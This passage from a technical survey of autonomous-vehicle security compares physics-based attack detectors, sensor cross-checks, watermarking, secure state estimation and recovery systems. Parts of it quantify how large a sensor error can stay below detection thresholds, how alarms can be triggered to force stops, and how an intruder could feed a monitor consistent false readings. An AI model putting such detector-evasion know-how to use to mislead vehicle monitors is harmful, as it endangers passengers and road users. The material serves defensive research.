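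*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares different analyses of the same image. One network draws boxes around objects and another outlines their exact shapes, and a pattern designed to fool one of them may leave the other's result intact. This check requires access to the image but not a model of motion.

### How far the camera can be trusted

PhyScout and PhySense both check the car's conclusions against camera images, so both need those images to be genuine. That assumption is reasonable for many attacks. A false GPS signal doesn't affect the camera. A sticker on a sign changes only a small part of the image, which still accurately records what is there, and only the network's interpretation is wrong.

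Xu and colleagues exclude software flaws and intrusions into the car's network from the attacks they consider, but their simulator tests replaced data inside Apollo, much as an intruder might, and PhyScout detected the change. It should therefore also work against a zero-day that lets someone falsify the position or the list of objects, provided the images reach the checker unaltered. If the intruder can replace the images too, PhyScout will compare the false data with a false scene. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the camera alone creates a single point of failure, and Yu and colleagues warn that attacks on the sensors could corrupt PhySense's measurements.

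A motion check can cover part of this gap. In a test on a model car, SAVIOR used the equations of motion to detect false camera images.

The camera can also fail without any attack. Xu and colleagues exclude very dim light and heavy fog, in which few feature points would be visible. Plain surfaces cause a similar problem even in daylight, because they have few corners. The blank side of a white trailer would probably give PhyScout little to follow, although Xu and colleagues compare their relabelled-vehicle test to an accident in which a Tesla's software mistook a white truck for the sky. PhySense doesn't depend on corners in this way. Its road tests included evening streets and garages, because the screens and the projector were too faint to fool the network in daylight.

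Traffic that blocks the view is a bigger problem for PhySense. It can use earlier frames to bridge a short interruption, but when a bus hides most of a car for several seconds, its estimates of the car's box, size and motion become unreliable. Yu and colleagues regard long occlusions as an unsolved problem for three-dimensional recognition in general. PhyScout should cope better when an object is completely out of sight, because the object's feature points disappear too and the test for hidden objects has nothing to match.

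PhyScout and PhySense also differ in the objects they cover. PhySense's tests included bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks, but no road signs. Most of the evidence PhySense uses would not distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign, because they are about the same size and neither moves, although the way other drivers slow down might help.

### Comparing sensors with one another

A monitor can avoid relying on one camera by comparing several sensors. Jindi Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), compares distances, because a LiDAR measures them directly and a pair of cameras can calculate them from the difference between their views.

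With three cameras, A, B and C, there are three pairs to compare with the LiDAR. If someone blinds camera A, the pairs A–B and A–C disagree with the LiDAR, but B–C still agrees. If all three pairs disagree, the LiDAR is probably at fault. The method can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors in a car with one LiDAR and n cameras. The simplest consistency checks only detect that something is wrong, but this one also identifies which sensor the car should ignore. It requires extra cameras with overlapping views, and with only two cameras it can detect an attack but not locate it.

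Sensors can also disagree when there is no attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of ghost objects that a mirror creates in LiDAR data, considers a monitor that rejects any LiDAR object the camera can't confirm. At night, the camera may miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects clearly, and the monitor would then reject it. A thermal camera would help, since there is no warm or cold object where the ghost appears to be, but few cars have one.

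*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, November 2026) solves part of this problem with the LiDAR alone. A roadside mirror reflects the LiDAR's own pulses to a real object and back, so the sensor records a copy of that object behind the mirror. Because every pulse is genuine, the fingerprints that newer sensors use against false pulses don't help.

MirrorGuard relies on three consequences of the reflection. A ghost point always lies in a direction that passes through the mirror. The mirror is opaque, so no direct pulse could have come back from behind it. The light has also bounced off the mirror twice, which makes the ghost dimmer. If the mirror reflects 80% of the light each time, only 64% is left. MirrorGuard looks for large flat surfaces, confirms a suspected ghost over several scans and deletes its points before any other software uses them.

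On nine recordings of the real attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the ghost's points and left 99.99% of 22.9 million other points untouched. In a simulator, a car running Autoware without MirrorGuard stopped for the ghost on every drive, and when another car was behind it, the following car rear-ended it. With MirrorGuard, there were no such stops or crashes. MirrorGuard takes 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor and needs no training data. It does not cover curved or moving mirrors, objects hidden by a mirror, or the effects of weather.

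MirrorGuard is precise because its task is narrow. Its designers already knew about mirror attacks, whereas PhyScout looks for any departure from the geometry of the scene and might expose an attack that nobody has described. MirrorGuard tests physics rather than stored patterns, but it is closer to signature-based detection than PhyScout is.

Comparisons between sensors rely on an attacker being unable to deceive all of them in a coordinated way. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies, gives a simulated example in which coordinated false signals defeated the fusion of camera and LiDAR data. It lists defences that account for consistency between sensors as a research gap, although Zhang's thesis had proposed one four years earlier. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, which concerns malicious code inside the LiDAR, recommends comparisons between sensors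 only as a secondary defence. Its first priority is ensuring that each sensor runs only manufacturer-approved software, because a compromised LiDAR can keep sending plausible-looking data.

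## How large an error can stay below the alarm threshold

Every detector that compares sensor readings with a physical model has to ignore small differences between the two. Quinonez and colleagues point out that if a model could predict a vehicle's motion exactly, the vehicle would need no sensors, because its computer could drive from the commands alone. Tyres slip, roads tilt and sensors are noisy, so there is always some difference. An error small enough to look like this ordinary difference raises no alarm.

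SAVIOR's running sum, CUSUM, subtracts a fixed allowance (0.02 radians per second in the earlier example) from each residual. Suppose the gyroscope always reads 0.02 too far to the left and has no other noise. Each sample adds 0.02 to the sum and the allowance takes 0.02 away, so the sum stays at zero however long the error lasts.

Now suppose the car is on a straight road at 15 metres per second and gets its heading only from that gyroscope. Its computer calculates that the car is turning slightly left and steers right to compensate, so the car leaves its course along a gentle curve:

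sideways error = ½ × speed × error in turning rate × time²

| Time | Error in heading | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.1° | 0.15 m |
| 2 s | 2.3° | 0.60 m |
| 3 s | 3.4° | 1.35 m |
| 5 s | 5.7° | 3.75 m |

In the FusionRipper study, an error of 0.895 metres was enough to put a car off a local road. This car reaches that error after about 2.4 seconds, and the detector has still not raised an alarm.

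### Errors that grow and errors that fade

The error grows because the car calculates its heading by adding up turning rates, and its position by adding up movements in the direction of that heading. A constant error in the turning rate therefore makes the heading error grow steadily and the sideways position error grow with the square of the time. A constant error in speed makes the position error grow steadily, because speed is added up only once. If the speedometer reads 0.3 metres per second too low, the calculated position is 1.5 metres behind the true one after five seconds and 3 metres behind after ten. A constant error of 0.3 metres in the position reading does not grow, because the car does not add up position readings.

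An error fades when the car measures the affected quantity directly and corrects itself. If the speedometer reads too low for one second and then recovers, the car speeds up, and then the speed controller brings it back to the correct speed. The extra distance it covered remains, because the speed reading does not show it.

A direct measurement can also stop an error from growing while the attack continues. Suppose the car has a compass and, ten times a second, moves its heading estimate a fifth of the way towards the compass reading. Each time, the false gyroscope reading adds 0.002 radians to the heading error, and the compass correction removes a fifth of the accumulated error. The error settles at 0.008 radians, or about half a degree. The car still drifts sideways at 12 centimetres per second, so it leaves the local road after about eight seconds instead of 2.4. To stop the drift, the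 car has to measure its sideways position as well.

### Measuring the worst undetected error

Quinonez and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector and does as much harm as possible without triggering it. They measure how far the vehicle deviates in 35 seconds and plot that distance against the expected time between false alarms, a method some of them had introduced in earlier work. If the vehicle stays safe under the worst undetected attack, it should also stay safe under weaker ones. Researchers usually judge a detector by how many attacks it detects at a given rate of false alarms, but that doesn't help with errors below the threshold, because the detector misses all of them.

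The plot shows that a sensitive setting limits the deviation that can go undetected but produces frequent false alarms, while a tolerant setting produces fewer false alarms but lets a larger deviation through. An allowance of 0.03 would have prevented the false alarm on the motorway exit, but it would also hide a gyroscope error of 0.03, which moves the car 5.6 metres sideways in five seconds instead of 3.75 metres.

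For CUSUM, a designer can calculate a limit in advance. If the sum has started from zero and raised no alarm during N samples, the residuals in those samples add up to at most:

N × allowance + threshold

With the earlier allowance of 0.02 and threshold of 0.5, this gives 1.5 for the 50 samples taken in five seconds. Each sample lasts a tenth of a second, so the heading error can't exceed 0.15 radians, and the threshold accounts for a third of that. Over a minute the limit is 1.25 radians, and the threshold accounts for only 4% of it. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the possible error in short attacks, but reducing it much in long ones requires a smaller allowance.

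In the SAVIOR team's tests, the linear method with its time window let through much larger errors than SAVIOR did. In one test, the team falsified a drone's altitude reading for 20 seconds, presumably in its simulator. The drone crashed without an alarm when the linear method was used, but with SAVIOR the undetected error changed the altitude only a little, and the drone returned to its proper height when the attack ended. In another test, SAVIOR detected a gyroscope error in less than a tenth of a second, while the linear method never detected it.

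These results are for a drone, and 35 seconds is a long time on the road. Akowuah and Kong argue in *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* that a detector should work to a deadline, after which an alarm comes too late to prevent damage. In the gyroscope example, that deadline is at most 2.4 seconds. They also found no standard measure for comparing detectors, and in their survey they list attacks that build up through small deviations as an open problem.

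The problem was still unsolved for cars as of 2026. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, Ohio State University, 2026) showed that a simulated car could leave its lane while its monitors raised alarms at close to their normal rate.

### Better models and outside references

A better model, such as AVMON's, leaves smaller residuals in normal driving, so the engineers can lower the allowance. But the sideways error grows with the square of time, so a lower allowance adds little time before the car leaves the road. Halving the allowance from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the error at any given moment, but the car still leaves the local road after about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.4. To keep it on the road for a full minute, the allowance would have to be about 600 times smaller than 0.02, and a model of a car on real tyres is unlikely to be that accurate.

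A reference that measures position directly works better, because the error it permits does not grow. The lane-marking check LD3 compares the car's calculated distance from the lane's centre with the distance its camera measures. Suppose it runs ten times a second with the earlier illustrative settings, an allowance of 0.3 metres and a threshold of 1 metre. A constant error of 0.3 metres would never trigger the alarm, but the car would stay in its lane. The drift from the false gyroscope readings exceeds the allowance after 1.5 seconds and triggers the alarm at 2.1 seconds, when the car is 0.66 metres off course. That is only a third of a second before it would leave the road, so an engineer would probably choose tighter settings. Using LD3 also makes the car depend on visible lane markings and trustworthy camera data.

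A second sensor that observes the same object can also provide the reference. Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Reality*, had one model car follow another at a distance of about 60 centimetres. The rear car measured the leader's forward and sideways distance with both its camera and its LiDAR. One CUSUM added up the differences between the two sensors' measurements, while a copy of SAVIOR checked each sensor separately.

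The team then made the camera image drift sideways at various speeds. SAVIOR raised an alarm only once the drift reached 70 pixels per frame, in an image 640 pixels wide, but at that speed it took just 0.04 seconds. The comparison between camera and LiDAR detected a drift of 5 pixels per frame, but took about 6 seconds. At 100 pixels per frame, the comparison took 0.17 seconds, still slower than SAVIOR. The team therefore recommends running both. In a separate test of a slow drift, SAVIOR's sum never passed a fifth of its alarm level, while the comparison raised an alarm once the two instruments disagreed by 10 centimetres.

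Comparing the camera with the LiDAR used about 5% of the small car's processor capacity. The comparison assumes that both sensors are working within their normal limits, so glare that confuses the camera could look like an attack. If both sensors drift in the same way, the difference between them stays small and the check misses the drift.

### Test signals in the commands

In a replay attack, an attacker replaces the car's live sensor readings with a recording from a real drive on the same road. The recorded readings obey the laws of physics and agree with one another, and they may also roughly match the car's current commands. One defence, called physical watermarking or dynamic watermarking, is for the car to add a small random signal to its own commands and look for the response in its sensors.

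*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) explains why the signal has to be random and secret. Otherwise, an attacker who controls a sensor and knows how the controller works can calculate every command and report the expected response. When part of the command is secret, the attacker does not know the whole command and cannot separate the effect of the secret part from ordinary noise.

For a system with one measured quantity, *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) describes the motion with a single equation. Written out in words, with the secret signal included, it is:

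next reading = a × present reading + b × (command + secret signal) + noise

The constants a and b describe the vehicle. The monitor has the secret signal, so it can predict the next reading and calculate the residual. If the reading is genuine, the residual is only noise, unrelated to the secret signal. If the reading comes from a recording, it lacks the response to the signal, so the residual varies with the signal.

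Suppose the car adds either 0.1 degrees or −0.1 degrees to its steering angle, at random, ten times a second. At 15 metres per second, the bicycle model predicts that each addition changes the turning rate by about 0.009 radians per second. If the gyroscope's random error is typically 0.01, a single reading is too noisy to reveal this change. But the monitor can multiply each residual by +1 or −1, to match the sign of the steering change, and take the average. Over 25 readings, the average should be zero, give or take 0.002, if the readings are live, but around −0.009 if they are a replayed recording. Live readings are very unlikely to produce an average that far from zero by chance.

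Collecting 25 samples takes 2.5 seconds, during which the car travels 37 metres. Halving the test signal would make the steering smoother, but the monitor would need four times as many samples for the same confidence. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes this trade-off in general terms, with a stronger signal making detection easier and control worse. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) treats the test signal, or watermark, as a physical disturbance that the car applies to itself.

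Porter, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, tested the method on a detailed car model in the simulator CarSim and on a one-tenth-scale rover. Both vehicles followed a path with bends and changes of speed, which earlier versions of the method did not handle well. Partway through, the team replaced the sensor readings with ones from a previous run. In 200 simulated runs and 20 rover runs, the average test value rose above the alarm threshold and stayed there.

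The test conditions made attacks easier to detect. In the simulator, position readings were typically off by a tenth of a millimetre, and in the laboratory a motion-capture system measured the rover's position and heading. The rover's watermark was also strong, typically changing the steering angle by 4 degrees, twice the steering angle of the car in the earlier bend example. Passengers would not accept that, and a gentler watermark with noisier sensors would take longer to reveal an attack. The team set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.002, which at ten checks a second would mean one false alarm every 50 seconds.

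Newer work applies watermarking to camera images, where no simple equation predicts the next reading. Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a compressed description of the next image from the current one and the watermarked command (*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, 2026). They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without touching a moving human arm. The system detected 29 of 30 replayed recordings with the watermark, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and none without it. It also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 runs with no attack, which would make it unusable in a taxi.

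Watermarking does little against the gyroscope error at the start of this section, because that gyroscope still measures the car's true motion, including the response to the test signal, and only adds 0.02 to it. Porter and colleagues prove that a test for the missing response misses any false signal added to a genuine reading, as long as the genuine reading isn't weakened. They therefore also test whether the residuals are larger than normal, but that test again has to tolerate ordinary model error. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) adds that persistent disturbances make watermarking less accurate unless the model accounts for them. A steady crosswind might be one such disturbance for a car.

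The watermark also has to stay secret. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes that the monitor needs control over a channel to the actuators, not just access to sensor readings. An intruder on an ordinary CAN bus might read the watermark along with the steering command. The power steering unit could add the watermark itself, but the monitor would then need a protected way to learn what the unit had added.

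### How many sensors an attacker can falsify

More sensors can help the car identify a false reading as well as raise an alarm. If two position sources differ by a metre, the monitor can detect that one is wrong but not which. If there are three sources and an attacker controls one, the other two agree, and the monitor can reject the false reading by majority vote.

Control theorists have a general version of this rule. They call a system observable if its state can be worked out from its readings over time and the known commands. For a car, the state includes position, heading and speed. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* credits Fawzi and colleagues with the result that, when an attacker falsifies up to s sensors and the monitor doesn't know which, it can recover the true state if and only if the system stays observable after removing any 2s sensors. To raise an alarm, the monitor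 only needs the system to stay observable after removing any s sensors.

It is not enough to count sensors, as a five-sensor example in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) makes clear. Applied to a car, it might look like this:

| Source | Reading |
|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Centre of the lane |
| LiDAR and map | Centre of the lane |
| Camera | 1 metre left of centre |
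| Radar and map | 1 metre left of centre |
| Speedometer | 15 metres per second |

If two sensors are false, either the camera and radar are false and the car is in the centre, or the satellite receiver and LiDAR are false and the car is a metre to the left. All the readings, including the speedometer's, would be identical in both cases, so the true position cannot be calculated. The system fails the condition because removing the four position sources leaves only the speedometer, which does not measure position. If a fifth position source replaced the speedometer, three correct sources would agree and only two could be false.

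The same reasoning shows why the condition is necessary in general and sufficient when there is no noise. If two possible states would produce the same readings on all but 2s sensors, an attacker can make half of those 2s sensors match one state and half match the other. For sufficiency, suppose two states each match the readings of all but at most s sensors. Then at least all but 2s of the sensors match both states. Under the condition, those sensors' readings are consistent with only one state, so the two states are the same.

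The rule extends beyond linear equations and false readings. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) gives a similar condition that is sufficient for some non-linear systems. If the attacker can falsify up to s sensors, there must be more than 2s sensors in total, and any group left after removing 2s of them must still allow a reliable estimate. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) covers attackers who also falsify the commands to up to r actuators. The monitor must be able to work out the state without the readings of any 2s sensors and without knowing what any 2r actuators are doing.

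Identifying which sensors have not been attacked can take a lot of computing. The simplest method tries every possible set of attacked sensors. With 20 sensors, there are 1,140 possible sets of 3 and 38,760 possible sets of 6, and a car would have to repeat the search many times a second. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* uses this method and mentions a faster one based on logical constraints.

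Noise allows a small error to go undetected. If uncompromised position sources normally differ by up to 20 centimetres, the monitor must also accept a compromised source that is wrong by about that much. For direct measurements of position, this error does not grow over time.

With five cameras and a LiDAR, the check in Jindi Zhang's thesis can identify three attacked sensors out of six, which is more than the 2s rule allows. This is presumably because the check does not account for false readings that support one another, whereas the 2s rule also covers an attacker who coordinates them.

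In practice, s is the hardest number to know, because it counts falsified sensors and a single flaw may affect several. Akowuah and Kong point out that duplicate sensors add cost, weight and power consumption, and that an attacker can often fool them all with the same equipment. Sensors of different types are harder to fool together because each type works on a different physical principle. Duplicate sensors can also share software flaws. If a car has four LiDARs of one model and their firmware contains a zero-day, an attacker who can reach all four may falsify them at once. By the 2s rule, the car would then need to stay observable no matter which eight of its sensors were removed.

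## What the car does after an alarm, and how the monitor is protected

A monitor that checks the car ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of the checks during normal driving raise a false alarm of an attack, the car has 36 false alarms an hour. Having only one in 10,000 hours would require a rate of about 3 false alarms per billion checks, assuming the checks are independent.

| False-positive rate per check | False alarms at ten checks a second |
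|---|---|
| 2% | 720 an hour |
| 0.1% | 36 an hour |
| 1 in a million | one in 28 hours |
| 2.8 in a billion | one in 10,000 hours |

In practice, checks are not independent. One wet bend may cause fifty false reports in five seconds, followed by none for a week. This is less of a nuisance than fifty separate alarms, so the time between false alarms is more informative than the rate per check.

Published detection rates come from tests that allowed far more false alarms. SAVIOR's false-positive rate in the drone tests was just under 2%. In a test with a blinded depth camera, Tsai and colleagues' best detector caught all 13,902 attack samples but wrongly flagged 155 of 3,893 normal ones, or 4%. Neither result shows how many attacks the detector would catch if its false-positive rate were millions of times lower.

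Such a low rate is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 hours of driving without one. A hundred taxis driving ten hours a day could do that in a month, but a research group with a model car could not. Even at that rate, a fleet of a thousand such taxis could average up to one false alarm a day.

Real attacks would probably be even rarer than false alarms. If a car is attacked once every million hours and has a false alarm once every 10,000 hours, it will have a hundred false alarms for every real one. The car's response to an alarm therefore has to be safe when nothing is wrong.

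### Mild and drastic responses

The mildest response to an alarm is to ignore one sensor. If the satellite position disagrees with the LiDAR and the wheel speeds, the car can stop using the satellite position and keep driving, and the passengers will not notice. To do this, the monitor must identify which sensor is wrong, and the car must have enough other sensors to drive without it.

The car can also correct a reading instead of discarding it. *RACF* (2026) describes a small test car that corrects its measured distance to an object only when its depth camera and LiDAR disagree. The correction has to fit the car's motion. For example, at half a metre per second, the distance to a stop sign should shrink by 5 centimetres every tenth of a second. The method had smaller distance errors than the others compared at every strength of attack.

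If no other sensor measures the same quantity, the car can substitute a prediction from its motion model. It can also slow down, stop or ask a person for help. A false alarm does more harm when the response is more drastic, so engineers could set a low threshold for dropping a sensor and a much higher one for an emergency stop.

### Replacing only the false sensor

Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues built DeLorean, a recovery system for drones and ground rovers (*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, 2022). It starts when a separate detector raises an alarm.

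DeLorean first looks for the sensor giving false readings. It measures how much each quantity, such as position or rate of turn, changes from one moment to the next. The team recorded 15 to 25 ordinary trips per vehicle and set a limit for each quantity at the median change plus three standard deviations. If the change exceeds the limit in two successive comparisons, DeLorean flags the sensor that supplies that quantity. In simulation, it identified the right sensors in 95% of cases, compared with 60% for a method based on SAVIOR's residuals.

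DeLorean then needs a record of the vehicle's state from before the attack. It records the state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds and, after an alarm, discards the current window and uses the previous one. Starting from the last trusted state, it applies the equations of motion and the recorded commands step by step to calculate what the attacked sensors should read now. It keeps using the other sensors.

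An earlier method replaced all the sensors, even if only some were false. When the team falsified a drone's satellite position and accelerometer readings, that method left the drone without any measurement of its height. The drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and later landed 15 metres from its target. In a similar flight with DeLorean, the drone strayed by at most 1.5 metres during take-off and landed where it should.

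| Types of sensor falsified | Missions completed, all sensors replaced | Missions completed, DeLorean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% |

These results are from simulation. On four real vehicles, DeLorean completed 92.5% of missions on average and caused no crashes. A mission counted as complete if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination. That margin is reasonable for a drone over a field, but it is wider than a two-lane road. The tests also had no obstacles.

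The diagnosis also provides a second check on the alarm. In 20 simulated flights per method, with wind of 15 kilometres per hour, the detectors each raised false alarms in three or four flights (15 to 20%), while DeLorean activated recovery needlessly in one (5%). A gust of wind or a slippery road can cause false positives in both checks at once, so the second check helps less than it would if the two were independent. Two independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would both be wrong only once in a million cases.

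### Recovery that keeps to the rules

A recovery method must keep the vehicle out of dangerous places as well as prevent an immediate crash. In one test, a method saved a drone from a nosedive but kept it flying at 15 metres, below the 25-metre minimum in its instructions. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) therefore trains a controller to follow such instructions during an attack.

The controller learned by trial and error in a simulator to follow twelve rules, written so that a program could score them, such as staying more than 5 metres from obstacles and less than 10 metres from the planned path. Its score fell gradually as it came closer to breaking a rule. It broke no rules in 500 missions with this scoring, compared with about 25% of the time with a pass-or-fail score, even without an attack. The controller then trained against a second program that earned points by making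 it fail, while DeLorean's reconstruction limited how false the controller's inputs could become.

The team tested having the controller drive the vehicle all the time and having it serve as a backup that takes over only after an alarm. As a backup, it learned four times as fast and recovered three times as fast, so the team chose that setup for the remaining tests.

SpecGuard recovered 92.1% of simulated vehicles from obvious attacks and 90.4% from stealthy ones. It caused no collisions, even when recovery failed. DeLorean recovered about 46% and 43% in the same tests. Its earlier results were far higher, but these tests included obstacles and required the vehicle to finish within 5 metres of its target. SpecGuard also recovered a real rover in all 20 of its missions and a real drone in 18 of 20.

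Both papers' tests used software to insert false readings, but neither paper covers attacks on the vehicle's software. Dash and colleagues also consider only one falsified sensor at a time and leave out false LiDAR, radar and camera signals. Their results suggest that a vehicle can survive a false gyroscope or satellite reading, but not that it can survive an attack on its software.

### Why predictions soon go wrong

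A predicted reading has no measurement to correct it, so its errors build up like the gyroscope error in the previous section. DeLorean's last trusted state may be 15 seconds old when recovery begins. Suppose a car at 15 metres per second has lost every trustworthy source of position, and its model overestimates the rate of turn by just 0.002 radians per second. Over those 15 seconds, the calculated position drifts sideways by:

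½ × 15 × 0.002 × 15² = 3.4 metres

That drift is about the width of a lane, and it happens before the car starts to recover. A shorter recording would reduce the drift, but a slow attack might then corrupt the whole recording. In one simulated flight, a slowly growing attack lasted a full window and moved the drone 3.3 metres off course. The drone still recovered, but a car that drifted that far would have left its lane.

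The distance to the vehicle ahead has the same problem. *TRACER* (2026), a proposal for adaptive cruise control, notes that recovering the right speed does not restore the right gap, because the gap depends on the accumulated difference between the two vehicles' speeds. *TRACER* aims to restore both, and starts recovery when the car stops following the vehicle ahead sensibly.

A prediction is therefore mainly useful to a car for a few seconds, while the car switches to another sensor or slows down. Lane markings or a good LiDAR match to the map can extend that time.

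### Stopping may be what the attacker wants

Whether stopping is the safest response depends on where the car is. A car that stops in a tunnel or on a level crossing creates a new danger. As with LD3, the car also needs a trustworthy reading to steer by while it brakes.

If the car stops at every alarm, an attacker can stop it by triggering the monitor instead of deceiving it. Steering a car off the road with false satellite signals takes careful timing, but faking a sudden 50-metre jump in its position is enough to trigger an alarm. A transmitter beside a busy road might then stop every robotaxi within range. The attacker could do this to block traffic, rob a passenger or cause a rear-end collision, much as with the ghost vehicles that Zhang and colleagues describe. A better detector would make this attack more reliable, because the monitor would be correctly detecting false signals.

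Dropping the satellite receiver and continuing with the LiDAR avoids this, but it leaves the car relying on fewer sensors. An attacker could therefore use an obvious attack on one sensor to prepare a subtle attack on another. After an alarm, the car should trust its remaining sensors less and probably slow down, even if it can still drive normally.

### Graded responses and human help

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a response that grows with the risk. Their system, RAIL, scores three signs of trouble from 0 to 1: a difference between the planned and actual curve of the car's path, a short time to collision, and LiDAR readings unlike those in normal driving. It combines them with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3:

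risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × path) × (1 − 0.4 × collision) × (1 − 0.3 × LiDAR)

If the path score is 0.9 and the other two are 0.1, the risk is 0.32, just over the threshold of 0.3, so RAIL intervenes. It selects a protective action, such as limiting the steering or speed, and blends it with the original command. Suppose the driving software orders 4 degrees of steering and the protective action is 0 degrees. If RAIL gives the protective action three-quarters of the control, the wheels turn by 1 degree. With these weights, even the worst possible LiDAR score raises the risk only to 0.3, so RAIL doesn't intervene unless another sign also raises the risk slightly.

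The team tested RAIL in a driving simulator with a person ready to take over. In one attack, false commands shifted the steering or throttle by up to half its range for five seconds at a time. In the other, a ghost obstacle appeared 4 metres ahead.

| Attack | Reached the destination safely | Person took over | Attack caused a crash or left the car off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| False commands | 68% | 37% | 34% |
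| Ghost obstacle | 80% | 3% | 11% |

In attacks that used false commands, the best earlier method needed a person to intervene in 74% of runs, and 65% of those runs ended in a crash or off the road. RAIL roughly halved both figures, but a failure rate of about one in three is still far from safe.

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so a person would have to help remotely. If that person needs three seconds to understand the situation, a car moving at 15 metres per second will have travelled 45 metres, and help would come too late in an emergency. Remote help is more useful once the car has stopped or is moving slowly.

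Remote assistance gives attackers another route into the car. Ghosh and colleagues identify false steering commands as a high risk when a person drives a car over a mobile network. The danger should be smaller if the remote person only suggests waypoints and the car does the steering, because the car can check each suggestion against its own sensors. The remote person also relies on the car's sensor data to see the road, and an intruder may have falsified that data.

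### Backup software

If the fault is in the car's software, replacing a sensor reading does not remove the intruder. Tsai and colleagues protect a small test car by computing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its object-recognition files and settings. Changing even one character produces a different hash. If the hash does not match a protected copy, the car switches to backup recognition software and restores the original files, without an emergency stop.

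The car detected every alteration, at speeds up to 1.75 metres per second. In one example, it noticed the change after 0.03 seconds and restored the files 0.002 seconds later. In another, it stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack. The team checked the files every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, so the average delay would normally be longer than 0.03 seconds. A full-size car has many more files, so Tsai and colleagues suggest checking only the most important ones.

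A hash check reveals changed files, but a zero-day is a flaw in the original software, and an exploit that runs only in the computer's memory may not change any files. Restoring the original software also restores the flaw, so the attacker can use it again. An identical backup has the same flaw, but a backup written by another team with different code is less likely to have it.

### What the monitor has to control

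A physical check works against software zero-days only if the malicious code cannot control the monitor or everything the monitor reads. An intruder could turn the wheels sharply to the right while sending the monitor a steering angle of zero, a turning rate of zero and a position that moves straight along the lane. These readings are consistent with one another, so the residual is zero and the monitor raises no alarm.

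Quinonez and colleagues place SAVIOR's check in the operating system's kernel or in the firmware, and assume that the attacker cannot alter it. If other programs in the vehicle may be malicious, they add two conditions. The monitor must receive data directly from each sensor, so that no other program can falsify the readings on the way. It must also be the only program allowed to send commands to the motors, so that an intruder cannot send commands that bypass the monitor.

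Their prototype did not meet these conditions. It received its readings through the vehicle's shared message system, and on the model car it only published a warning for other programs to act on. The team was mainly concerned with outside attacks and left an automatic response to future work.

If the monitor has sole control over the commands, it could also disable the steering or brakes when it fails or raises a false alarm. Engineers would have to give it a backup and decide what it should do when it blocks a command.

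### Separate hardware, isolation and signed messages

The most direct way to protect a monitor is to put it on a separate small computer with its own gyroscope and accelerometer. An intruder in the driving computer could not change those readings. But the monitor must also refuse software updates from the driving computer, or the intruder could install their own software on it, as Valasek and Miller did to get past the Jeep's second chip.

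A cheaper approach is to isolate programs from each other on one computer. *Guardauto* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) divides Autoware into eight parts, such as localisation and motion planning, and runs them in separate virtual machines or containers. Each part has its own guard, which watches for failures and can restart the part or restore a backup. If sensing fails, localisation may also seem faulty because it is receiving bad data, so the guards trace the flow of data to find the original fault and repair only that part.

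This makes it harder for an intruder in one part to reach another. However, Cheng and colleagues assume that the underlying operating system and the software that separates the virtual machines are trustworthy. A zero-day in either could give an attacker access to every part and every guard. Restarting a part, like restoring files, leaves the original flaw in place.

Signed messages protect readings and commands on shared wiring. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and the receiver uses the key to check the code. An intruder without the key cannot forge or alter a message, and a counter in each message stops an intruder from replaying old ones. The original CAN bus lacks this protection. The codes take up space and processing time, and in 2020 Cheng and colleagues wrote that this burden had hindered practical use.

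A signature shows who sent a message but not whether the message is true. An intruder who takes over the steering-angle unit can sign false angles with the unit's own key, and a spoofed satellite receiver will sign a false position. A physical check can detect both if it has a reading the attacker does not control. Signatures protect the monitor's inputs and physical checks test their content, so the two defences work best together.

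All three measures shift trust to something smaller, such as a separate chip, an operating-system kernel or a key. These can contain zero-days too, but a small monitor is easier to examine than a whole driving system.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements that carmakers must meet to get approval for new vehicles. Ghosh and colleagues report that it applies in 54 countries from 2024 and requires manufacturers to detect, log and report security incidents across their fleets. The industry's engineering standard for this work, ISO/SAE 21434, requires companies to watch for new threats, assess weaknesses and plan their response to incidents throughout a vehicle's life.

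Neither requires a physical-consistency check. Both describe what a manufacturer must achieve and let it choose the technology. A company could therefore rely on a detector that looks only at network messages, as most vehicle detectors do. In 2020 AUTOSAR, an industry partnership for car software, published a specification that gives different detectors a common format for reporting security events.

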